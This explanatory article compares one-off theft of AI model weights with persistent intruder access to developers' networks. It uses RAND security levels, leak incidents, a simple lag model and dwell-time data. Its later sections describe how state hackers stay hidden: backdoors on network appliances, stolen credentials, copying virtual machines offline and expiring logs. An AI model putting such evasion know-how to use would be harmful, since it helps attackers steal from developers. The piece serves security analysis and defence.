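# One-off theft of an AI model versus lasting access to the developer's networks

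## What can be stolen from an AI developer, and the two ways of losing it

A company that builds advanced AI models can lose its work to a rival, which may be another company or a foreign state, in two ways. In a one-off theft, the rival takes a single copy of a model and has no access afterwards. With persistent access, the rival keeps a hidden presence in the company's computer systems or among its staff, and continues to collect new models and research results as the company produces them.

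Newer models usually overtake a leading one within months, so a single stolen copy loses its edge, but an intruder who still has access to the developer's networks can steal a newer one. How much a rival gains also depends on what it steals, because the possible targets differ in what they let the thief do and in what the thief must already have to use them.

### What a rival would want

CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, defines a model's weights as the billions of numerical parameters that training adjusts and that represent the model's knowledge. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Customers of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude send requests to machines the developer controls and never receive the weights, so the developer can watch for misuse and close accounts. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity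 professor at New York University, told CBS News that such safeguards become meaningless once people have the weights. He was talking about models that companies publish on purpose, but the same applies to stolen weights.

Weights are also expensive to produce. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, describes them as the product of all the costly inputs to a model: computing power, training data and improvements in method. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief avoids that expense but still needs the architecture, meaning the model's structure before training begins, and the computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half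 a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but that figure describes light use. A state that wants to run thousands of copies at once needs a data centre.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training as well as at the end. A checkpoint from the middle of a training run makes a poor product because it lacks whatever the remaining training would have added, but it can give a rival a look at a model months before release. A rival with its own engineers could also continue training it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that techniques applied after the main training run can greatly increase capability without the expense of full retraining.

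A rival can also steal the code that trains and runs the models. A complete training pipeline can take tens of thousands of lines, so stealing one saves the engineering time needed to write it. The rival still has to supply the chips and the data, and probably has to adapt the code to its own hardware.

The last kind of asset is research secrets, the unpublished methods and results that let a developer train better models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, a term that includes new architectures, ways of cleaning data, and techniques for improving a model after its main training or running it cheaply. Some exist as code or internal documents, and some only in researchers' heads. Many are so much smaller than a file of weights that an employee can give one away in conversation.

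A stolen secret improves every model the thief trains from then on, but it does not give the thief a working model. The RAND team's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its further training. A rival that had obtained the method before it was published could have made each of its later models more useful.

According to the same report, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a developer whose methods are a year out of date needs nearly three times the computing power to match one that is current. This helps explain why a rival short of chips might prefer to steal methods rather than weights. However, the trend is an average for the whole field, and much of the progress behind it was public, so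 it does not measure what one company's private methods are worth.

A stolen training recipe is worth little to a group without computers, data and skilled engineers, unless it can sell the recipe to someone who has them. Some secrets give an advantage for years, and others for only weeks, until other researchers discover the same thing.

### One theft, or a lasting presence

As an example of one-off theft, suppose that a developer finishes a new model every January and July. In January a technician at its data centre copies the newest model's weights onto a drive, gives the drive to a rival and resigns. The rival's engineers have the model running by March. The developer finishes a better model in July and a better one again the following January, but the rival still has only the weights the technician copied.

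Suppose the rival's hackers steal an engineer's password instead. They use it to create a second account, which nobody at the company notices. They copy the January weights, come back for the July weights, and come back again the next January. Between visits they read the research team's internal documents. The company finds the account in April of the second year. This is persistent access. The rival would also have persistent access if it had recruited the engineer instead of hacking the company.

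Several terms describe what happens in these stories:

- The rival's *lag* is the number of months by which its best usable model trails the leader's. After the single theft the lag almost disappears in March, then opens again in July. By the following January it has reached twelve months, unless the rival's own researchers have done better in the meantime.
- The *delay to use* is the time from the developer finishing a model to the rival having its stolen copy in service, two months in the first story.
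- The *copying interval* is the time between one successful copy and the next. For the hackers with the hidden account it is six months.
- *Dwell time* runs from an intruder's first entry to its detection, here about fifteen months.
- *Exfiltration* means moving data out of the victim's systems without permission. Hackers who have found the weights and duplicated them on another of the developer's own servers have not yet exfiltrated anything.
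- *Eviction* means removing the intruder together with every route by which it could return. If the company changes the engineer's password and misses the second account, it has not evicted anyone.

How much it matters that a stolen model becomes outdated depends on the thief's purpose. When Luisa Rodriguez asked about this in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, a co-author of both RAND reports, accepted that newer models reduce the value of stolen weights in a competition between countries. He thought a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, likewise warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Nevo worried more about abuse, because someone could still use a stolen model to do something terrible after its developer had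 built a better one. One theft may therefore be all a terrorist group needs. The case for keeping access to the developer's networks is strongest for a rival that wants to keep up.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Whether a rival can keep its access to a developer's networks depends on the rival's resources and the developer's defences. The standard terms for describing both come from RAND's 2024 report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. The report sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged, and the table condenses them.

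| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
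| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

An insider belongs to OC3 because access makes up for having far less money and expertise than a criminal group. The top two classes also have non-financial resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

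The higher security levels offer less assurance. A system at SL3 can likely stop criminal groups and insiders. A system at SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state agencies, and someone could plausibly claim the same of an SL5 system against those agencies' top-priority operations. The part of the scale that covers states is also the least settled, because the experts disagreed more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers.

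Duration is the part of RAND's definitions that bears most on persistent access. Its top two classes cover operations that last a year or several years, which is long enough for a developer to finish more than one model. The attackers may not be inside the network for all of that time. If they spent eleven months finding a way in and one night copying a file, that would still be a one-off theft. But a team with a year's funding can wait for the next model, unlike an amateur with a few days. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so such a state could target all of the few companies that lead in AI.

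The second RAND report adds separate security levels for research secrets to those for weights. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its secrets if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. It could then stop most year-long state operations against its weights but still lose its secrets to an insider or a criminal group. An intruder who cannot reach the weights may therefore have good reason to stay in the network and look for secrets.

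### The public record of stolen weights

There are almost no known thefts from AI developers, though these would be the best evidence of which kind of loss is likelier. In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

RAND's 2024 report counted slightly differently. It mentions at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The later review does not count these as thefts, perhaps because they were leaks. RAND does not describe a rival taking the weights for itself in either case.

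An employee of Elon Musk's company xAI posted a private access key on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). The security firm GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models, some of them unreleased or still in development. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. During those two months, a stranger could have used the key to put questions to xAI's unfinished models, but could not have copied the models themselves and would have lost access as soon as xAI cancelled the key.

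The closest thing to a confirmed case since December 2025 involves Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders used its internal credentials in early October 2026. They got in again on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted its development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The company's first notice reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models, but its account had changed by 9 November. The intruders had reached fragments of datasets and unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, according to 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*.

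It is unclear what "unfinished" means here. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls the weights incomplete, which could mean part of a file or a model still in training. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes the models as "partially created". Greig does not mention weights. The victim hosts models and is not a leading developer. The attackers were criminals who wanted to resell access to AI services, so the weights seem to have been incidental.

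No confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public since the *International AI Safety Report*. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) to ask about every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. In *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report on the letters, Alper notes that few cases of such theft are known and distinguishes them from the many complaints by OpenAI and Anthropic that Chinese firms train their own models on the outputs of American ones.

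The short public record of thefts is weak evidence that they are rare. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims may not know about a theft, or may prefer not to disclose it. Persistent access is probably missing from the record more often than a clumsy single theft, because an intruder who plans to return has a strong reason to avoid detection. Evidence on how long intruders stay and how often they copy data must therefore come mostly from other industries, where investigators have reconstructed break-ins and insider cases in detail.

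## How a rival's lag changes after one theft and under repeated copying

The rival's lag depends on how long an intruder stays and how often it copies the leader's model. The simple example below was made for this reference and uses round numbers. It assumes that the leader's best model improves by the same amount every month.

### A simple model of the lag

The model uses four quantities:

- L0 is the lag the rival would have without any theft, in months.
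- d is the delay to use, also in months.
- r is the rival's own pace as a share of the leader's. At r = 0 the rival can run a stolen model but not improve it. At r = 1 it improves the model as fast as the leader would.
- T is the copying interval in months.

Count time, t, from the day the first stolen copy goes into service. On that day the rival trails by d months, because the leader kept working while the rival moved the file and set it up. From then on the leader makes a month of progress every month and the rival makes only r of a month, so the lag grows by 1 − r each month. It stops growing at L0, when the models the rival would have built anyway have become as good as its improved version of the stolen one. After one theft, therefore:

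lag = min(L0, d + (1 − r)t)

The benefit of the theft runs out after (L0 − d)/(1 − r) months.

Under repeated copying the lag grows in the same way, but a fresh copy arrives every T months and brings it back down to d. The lag swings between d and d + (1 − r)T, and averages d + (1 − r)T/2. (This holds as long as each new copy arrives before the benefit of the previous one has run out.)

Suppose that L0 is 7 months, d is 1 month, r is 0.5 and T is 3 months. A single theft cuts the rival's lag from 7 months to 1. The lag then grows by half a month each month and returns to 7 months after a year. Over 24 months it averages 5.5 months, only 1.5 months less than it would have been without the theft. An intruder who copies the model every 3 months keeps the lag between 1 and 2.5 months, averaging 1.75.

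Suppose that the developer finds the intruder after about a year. Stolen copies have gone into service in months 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the intruder takes a fifth just before being evicted. That copy goes into service in month 12, so the rival's lag is back at its lowest point about a month after the eviction. The lag then takes another year to return to seven months. Its average over the 24 months is about 2.9 months, which is closer to the result for an intruder who is never found than to the result for a single theft. If the developer had acted in time to prevent the fifth copy, the average would have been about 3.5 months.

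The results depend heavily on r, as the table shows for L0 = 7, d = 1 and T = 3.

| Rival's own pace (r) | Months of benefit from one theft | Average lag over 24 months: one theft | Copying for a year, then eviction | Copying throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.25 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5.5 | 2.9 | 1.75 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 3.4 | 1.75 | 1.3 |

A rival that cannot improve a stolen model cuts its average lag by less than a month with one theft, so it needs to copy repeatedly to gain much more. A rival with strong researchers gets more than half of the possible benefit from a single copy. Such a rival therefore has less need for persistent access, though it still gains about two months from it.

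A smaller L0 also makes a single theft less useful. If the rival would trail by only four months anyway, and r is 0.5, the benefit runs out after six months and the average lag over two years is 3.6 months instead of 4. The average under repeated copying stays at 1.75 months. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* similarly argues that buyers have little reason to pay for stolen weights if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind.

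Copying alone never brings the lag below d, so it cannot put a rival ahead of the leader. To get ahead, the rival would need an r above 1, at least for a while, which takes better ideas or more computing power than the leader has. Persistent access might help with the ideas, because the rival can read the leader's unpublished methods while keeping its own secret.

In practice, AI capability advances in jumps. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research organisation Epoch AI's index of model capability for about a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Copying about every three months would therefore suit a rival that wants every new leading model. However, the lead passes between several companies, and an intruder in one company's network gets only that company's models, so it may have to wait longer than three months for one worth copying.

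### How far rivals trail now

Estimates of L0 for Chinese developers, the rivals that most of the literature is about, ranged in 2026 from almost nothing to about nine months. The seven months in the example come from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one scale. American developers have made every leading model on that scale since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The four-month alternative also comes from Epoch AI, but it is the average gap since January 2026 between the best models with downloadable weights and the best closed ones.

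Those two figures may be closer than they look. In the same comparison, the gap between downloadable and closed models is 8 points on the index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months. A lag of only four months suggests that the leading models had just improved faster than usual.

The choice of tests makes a larger difference. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The tests in DeepSeek's own technical report suggested about two months. DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another. CAISI's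 estimate deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included questions that developers could not have seen.

The same dispute returned in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated a lag of about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most of its weight to coding and to multi-step tasks done with software tools. On the Epoch index, which accounts for each test's difficulty, the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months.

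Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It also failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 software flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. A government that steals a model for its hackers may therefore be further behind than the general indexes suggest, and have more to gain from the theft.

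The lowest estimates are given as percentages rather than months. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October 2026, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Converting a difference in scores into months requires knowing how fast scores rise, and a few points can represent a long time on a test that the leading models already do well on.

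Opinions about the size of the gap can also change faster than the models do. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated the United States' lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Within weeks, The Next Web (2026) noted, he was saying that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as good as the models on sale from OpenAI and Anthropic.

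By late November the estimates had moved the other way. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that downloadable models trailed by three to six months. It suggests that the lag of Chinese models could now grow to nine months because of tighter American rules on renting advanced chips abroad and better defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. It also reports an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Seven months is a reasonable middle value for L0. If L0 is nine months instead, the benefit of one theft lasts 16 months when r is 0.5.

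All of these estimates include the effect of existing leakage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper that argues for stricter controls on chips and model access, attributes much of China's closeness to smuggled chips and to distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so it has an interest in this explanation. But if the explanation is even partly right, or if somebody has stolen models without being caught, the lag without any leakage would be longer than the observed lag.

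Public comparisons also leave out models that developers have finished but not released. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees could use a version of Mythos Preview, possibly not the final one, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected partners got it on 7 April. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models AI companies that agree to slow down, includes such a delay because the delay lets a company build up a lead before rivals can respond. An intruder inside the company could copy the model during those weeks, so lags measured from public releases understate what a theft can gain.

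scaling01 distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking gap, which the simple model uses, is how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the rival will need to reach the leader's present model. The two are equal when both sides advance at the same pace, but in July 2026 the American trend on the Epoch index was steeper than the Chinese one. Kimi K3 was about five months behind by the backward-looking measure, while scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview between 8.6 and 11 months after its release, depending on whether the projection used the fastest Chinese developers or the country as a whole. By that estimate, a Chinese developer that stole Mythos Preview in April would have had a model of that level most of a year sooner than it could have built one.

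### Leakage and imitation in published models

The simple model seems to contradict itself. Without theft, the rival stays seven months behind, so it must be advancing as fast as the leader. Yet the model has it advancing at only half the leader's pace after a theft, and there is no obvious reason why it should slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers an answer, although his subject is international agreements to pause AI development. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University. In his model a follower advances in two ways:

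follower's progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term stands for diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. As the follower catches up, it has less to imitate and must rely more on its own research. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. It therefore takes 12 months, twice its initial lag, to catch a leader that has stopped completely.

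After a theft, the rival has the leader's model but, like a follower that has nearly caught up, has lost most of the benefit of following. Gan's fitted values imply that, at equal capability, the follower's own research advances at about 13% of the leader's pace (r = 0.13), which is less favourable to the thief than r = 0.5. At that rate and with no diffusion, the benefit of one theft would run out in about seven months.

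In Gan's model, though, diffusion resumes as soon as the gap reopens, and with δ at about 0.106 it closes around a tenth of the gap every month. The lag after a theft therefore grows quickly at first and then more slowly, whereas in the simple model it grows in a straight line up to a limit. Gan's values can be put into the simple model if the leader's pace stays constant. The lag without theft is then 8.2 months, and the benefit of one theft halves about every six and a half months. Over two years, the lag averages 5.6 months after a single theft and 2.0 months with a new copy every three months, again with a one-month delay before use. These results are close to those of the simple model, so the advantage of repeated copying does not depend on the lag growing in a straight line. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, and he took several of his inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures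 Project, a forecasting group.

An older case provides better evidence. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, studied the information that East German informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They compared it with changes in total factor productivity, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. The espionage significantly narrowed the productivity gap with West Germany. They estimate that without it, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

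Two decades of spying helped East Germany but did not bring it level with West Germany. The gains were especially large in industries already close to the West German standard, which fits the idea that a rival needs skill of its own to use what it steals. Most of the benefit came from relatively few pieces of high-quality information. Lasting access may be valuable mainly because it gives the thief more chances to find such information. If so, a single well-aimed theft could be nearly as useful.

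The espionage also crowded out some of East Germany's ordinary research and development. If this happened to an AI developer that relied on stolen models, its r would fall over time, and it would fall behind quickly once it lost access. With r at 0.2, its lag would grow from one month back to seven in 7.5 months instead of 12. The simple model leaves out this drawback of persistent access, though East German factories are a distant comparison for AI companies.

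### When stolen material speeds up the rival's research

So far r has stayed fixed, but stolen research secrets can raise it. Suppose an intruder copies models for a year before losing access, and learns enough about the developer's methods to have an r of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Over 24 months, the rival's lag then averages 1.75 months, the same as for an intruder with an r of 0.5 who keeps access throughout. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper on cooperation and deterrence, likewise notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights may erase much of a developer's lead.

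This example overstates the thief's gain, since it assumes that the methods work from the first day and never become outdated. After an eviction they do become outdated as the leader finds better ones, and r would fall back towards 0.5. But the evicted intruder keeps what it has learned, so the developer's lead may take longer to recover than if only models had been stolen.

A stolen model may also raise r. Banerjee thinks weights alone teach a thief little about how the developer made the model, but he makes an exception for an unreleased model that greatly accelerates AI research, such as one that makes it five times as fast. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, argues similarly that stolen internal models could help China reach lasting parity with the United States. AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025,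 includes a theft of this kind.

Stealing a model that speeds up research only removes the leader's advantage from having it, because the leader still has the model too. Suppose the rival would work at half the leader's pace if both had the same tools. If only the leader has a model that makes research five times as fast, then r, the rival's pace as a fraction of the leader's, is 0.1. Stealing the model brings r back to 0.5.

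This affects how the benefit of a single theft fades in two opposite ways. A rival that starts seven months behind, works at a tenth of the leader's pace and has nothing to imitate falls another 0.9 months behind every month, so its lag reaches nearly 18 months after a year. With the stolen model, its lag after a year is seven months. The benefit of the theft has therefore grown from six months to almost 11, whereas in the simple model it would have disappeared. This is the strongest case for one well-timed theft, and it would also explain how a theft could put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, as Nevo thought possible.

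But the leader's next model may speed up research even more. If it makes research ten times as fast and the rival still has the old model, r falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A rival with persistent access can steal the new model too and keep working at half the leader's pace. The benefit of a single theft can therefore fade slowly while the leader's research tools stay the same, and quickly once they improve.

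These effects depend on how much the models accelerate research, and the fivefold figure is only Banerjee's example. A stolen model that does not accelerate research gives the thief the ordinary benefit, which fades over time. The timing of the theft also matters. If models come to accelerate research a great deal, one copy stolen at the start of that period could be worth more than several stolen the year before.

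### Computing power and fast progress

A rival that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei will produce 4% as much total computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Huawei's individual chips are also weaker. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT will have at most 2 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and 144 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 50 petaflops when running models and 288 gigabytes of memory.

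A rival could therefore reduce its lag to a month and still be able to run far fewer copies than the leader. The lag does not reflect this difference because it compares only the quality of the best models. Being limited to fewer copies matters more to a state than to a small team of hackers. Adapting stolen software to different chips would also lengthen the delay before the rival could use it.

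A shortage of chips also keeps r down. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic argues that an advantage in chips turns into an advantage in methods. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper, describes how this could happen once models do research themselves. Whoever has the most computing power could run more and better automated workers, which would find further improvements. A stolen model might then speed up the rival much less than it speeds up the leader. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that China's plentiful electricity cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

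If progress becomes much faster, a lag in months also becomes a poor measure of how far behind the rival is. Gan distinguishes the calendar lag, in months, from the capability gap. His scenario covers the 18 months from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader takes about 15 months to make the first half of the capability gains and about three months to make the second half. On average, a month of lag in the second half therefore represents five times as large a capability gap as a month in the first.

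In the example with L0 = 7, a rival that copies every three months trails by 1.75 months on average. During Gan's last three months, that rival would be further behind in capability than a rival trailing by seven months would have been earlier. It would have to copy more often and put each copy into service sooner to stay as close in capability as before. A developer that could not stop the copying would also gain more from slowing it down than it would have earlier.

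## How long state intruders stay before they are found

The intruder in the example above kept its access for about a year. State hackers have often stayed that long inside other kinds of companies, although the most recent figure for a typical espionage case is about four months.

### The recent measurements

The four-month figure comes from the *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that spent more than 500,000 hours in 2025 investigating break-ins for the organisations affected. The median dwell time was 14 days across all of its cases and 122 days for espionage. Cases of North Koreans in remote IT jobs also had a median of 122 days. The report's executive edition does not give the number of espionage cases, but it mentions groups that stayed for more than a year.

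Some of the longest recent stays occurred in a campaign named after its main tool, BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder send commands to a machine from outside. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) at Google describe break-ins at American law firms, technology companies, online software providers and outsourcing firms. The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days, though the researchers do not say how many victims that average covers. They blame a group with suspected links to China and others closely related to it.

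The 393 days are an average and the 122 days a median, so they are not directly comparable, because a few very long stays can raise an average a lot while hardly changing a median. If defenders were equally likely to find an intruder on each day of its stay, an average of 393 days would correspond to a median of about 272. That is still more than twice the median for espionage in general, as one might expect of an unusually stealthy campaign. The two figures are also not independent, because the espionage cases in the annual report probably include some of the BRICKSTORM cases Mandiant has handled since March 2025.

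### Older cases

Stays of about a year were already common more than a decade ago. Mandiant's *APT1* (2013) traced break-ins at 141 organisations since 2006 to a single group, which it identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. (China's defence ministry had called accusations of this kind groundless.) The group kept its access for an average of 356 days at 91 of the victims, and its longest stay lasted 1,764 days, or four years and ten months. The average leaves out the other 50 victims because the group was still active there or the investigators did not know when it had last been active.

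APT1 returned to networks from time to time over months or years, and in the vast majority of cases it kept stealing for as long as it had access. It took 6.5 terabytes of compressed data from one organisation over ten months. At another company, it repeatedly accessed executives' email accounts over two and a half years, including those of the chief executive and the general counsel. During the same period, according to press reports, China negotiated a price cut of more than 10% with that company. Mandiant acknowledges that the timing may be a coincidence. If the emails did help, the negotiators needed recent ones, which a single theft would not have supplied for long.

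Intruders stayed even longer at Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company. They used seven passwords stolen from executives, including the chief executive, and had been in the network since at least 2000, according to the Benton Institute's *Chinese Hackers Suspected In Long-Term Nortel Breach*. They downloaded technical papers, research reports and business plans. "They had access to everything", said Brian Shields, who led Nortel's internal investigation, in *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012). The company discovered the break-in in 2004, but the theft continued. In 2009 Shields found that hidden software on laptops was sending emails and other sensitive material to servers near Beijing, according to Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012).

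Dwell time ends at detection, so Nortel's was about four years. The intruders had access for more than twice that long. A rival benefits from the whole period of access, which dwell time understates whenever the victim is slow to evict the intruders.

These accounts of Nortel all go back to one *Wall Street Journal* report, which relied heavily on Shields. Route Fifty notes that a consultant at the security company Sophos warned against assuming that the hackers were Chinese, and China denied involvement. Nortel is evidence that access can last for most of a decade, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

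Mandiant's yearly figures for all cases seem to suggest that intruders no longer stay long before they are found. The median stay fell from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). An earlier SecurityWeek article gives 416 days for 2011 and 229 for 2013.

However, the mix of cases has changed. In its 2013 report, Mandiant attributed most of the break-ins it had investigated since 2004 to groups like APT1. Google Cloud reports that by 2024, 55% of the active groups Mandiant tracked were after money and only 8% were after intelligence. The early figures therefore mostly describe spies, and the recent ones mostly criminals. It is fairer to compare the 229 days of 2013 with the 122 days for espionage in 2025. By that measure, the typical espionage stay has roughly halved, while the figure for all cases has fallen by more than 90%.

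Espionage groups' share of cases doubled to 16% in 2025, partly reversing an earlier decline. The median time before intruders were found, across all cases, rose that year from 11 days to 14, and Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and the North Korean workers.

### Why spies can stay so long

Ransomware gangs lock up or steal a victim's data and then have to reveal themselves to demand money, whereas spies lose their source of information when the victim notices them. Many spies therefore use only tools already in the network, imitate administrators' normal work and delete their traces, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

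They also choose machines that security teams rarely watch. Companies usually install software on laptops and servers to alert the security team to suspicious behaviour, but this software generally cannot run on network appliances, such as firewalls and the gateways through which staff connect from home. Yoder and colleagues point out that many companies have no complete list of their appliances and do not include them in their central logs.

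An intruder on an appliance can also read passwords and other unencrypted data as they pass through it, without accessing a better-protected machine. Installing security updates promptly does not reliably keep intruders out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the first attack using a flaw came, on average, seven days before a fix existed.

In several of the BRICKSTORM break-ins, the intruders first put the backdoor on an appliance. They then used valid passwords, probably captured there, to log in to the server that manages the company's virtual machines (computers that exist only as software, so that many can share one physical machine). In at least two cases, they used this server to copy virtual machines that held the company's passwords. They never switched the copies on, so they could search the files without the security software inside running. Logs from one case show that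 they made a copy in under five minutes and deleted it less than half an hour after starting.

With valid passwords, the intruders could log in to internal code stores like any employee and download entire repositories. They also read the email of developers and system administrators. An AI developer's research secrets are probably kept in similar places, so an intruder with this access could collect them without accessing the weights.

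Companies commonly delete their logs after 90 days, which makes long stays harder to discover and reconstruct. With 90-day retention, the record of the original break-in would have expired about a month before anyone found the intruder in the median espionage case of 2025, and ten months before in the average BRICKSTORM case. A security team that hears about a new technique can check whether anyone is using it now, but without old logs it may be unable to tell whether someone used it a year ago. It also cannot work out everything the intruder has taken. Mandiant warns that such a victim may have to assume the worst.

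### Which way the figures err

Dwell-time statistics include only intruders who have been found. Those still inside are left out, and their stays are likely to be longer than the ones already counted. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies may keep finding traces of BRICKSTORM for at least two years. If intruders have been active in those networks all along, the 393-day average will prove too low.

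Figures on length of stay also leave out intruders who took something and left unnoticed. A short visit gives defenders few chances to notice it, so leaving these intruders out makes the typical stay look longer than it is.

A made-up example shows how large both effects could be. Suppose that 100 intruders plan to stay for a year and another 100 for a week, and that each has a 10% chance of being found in each month inside. Investigators would find about 72 of the first group, and the median stay among those 72 would be a little over four months. The other 28 would stay for the full year, so the median for all 100 would be about six and a half months. Investigators would find two or three of the intruders who planned to stay for a week.

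The resulting dwell-time statistics would understate how long patient intruders stay and leave out nearly all the quick thefts, so they cannot show whether one-off theft or lasting access is more common. They are better evidence of what an intruder can achieve if it tries to stay.

The estimates are too low because investigators who cannot find the original break-in can only count from the earliest surviving trace. In *APT1*, Mandiant acknowledges that many of its earliest dates understate how long the group had been in a network. Yoder and colleagues had the same difficulty with BRICKSTORM because evidence of the first entry had often disappeared by the time they arrived.

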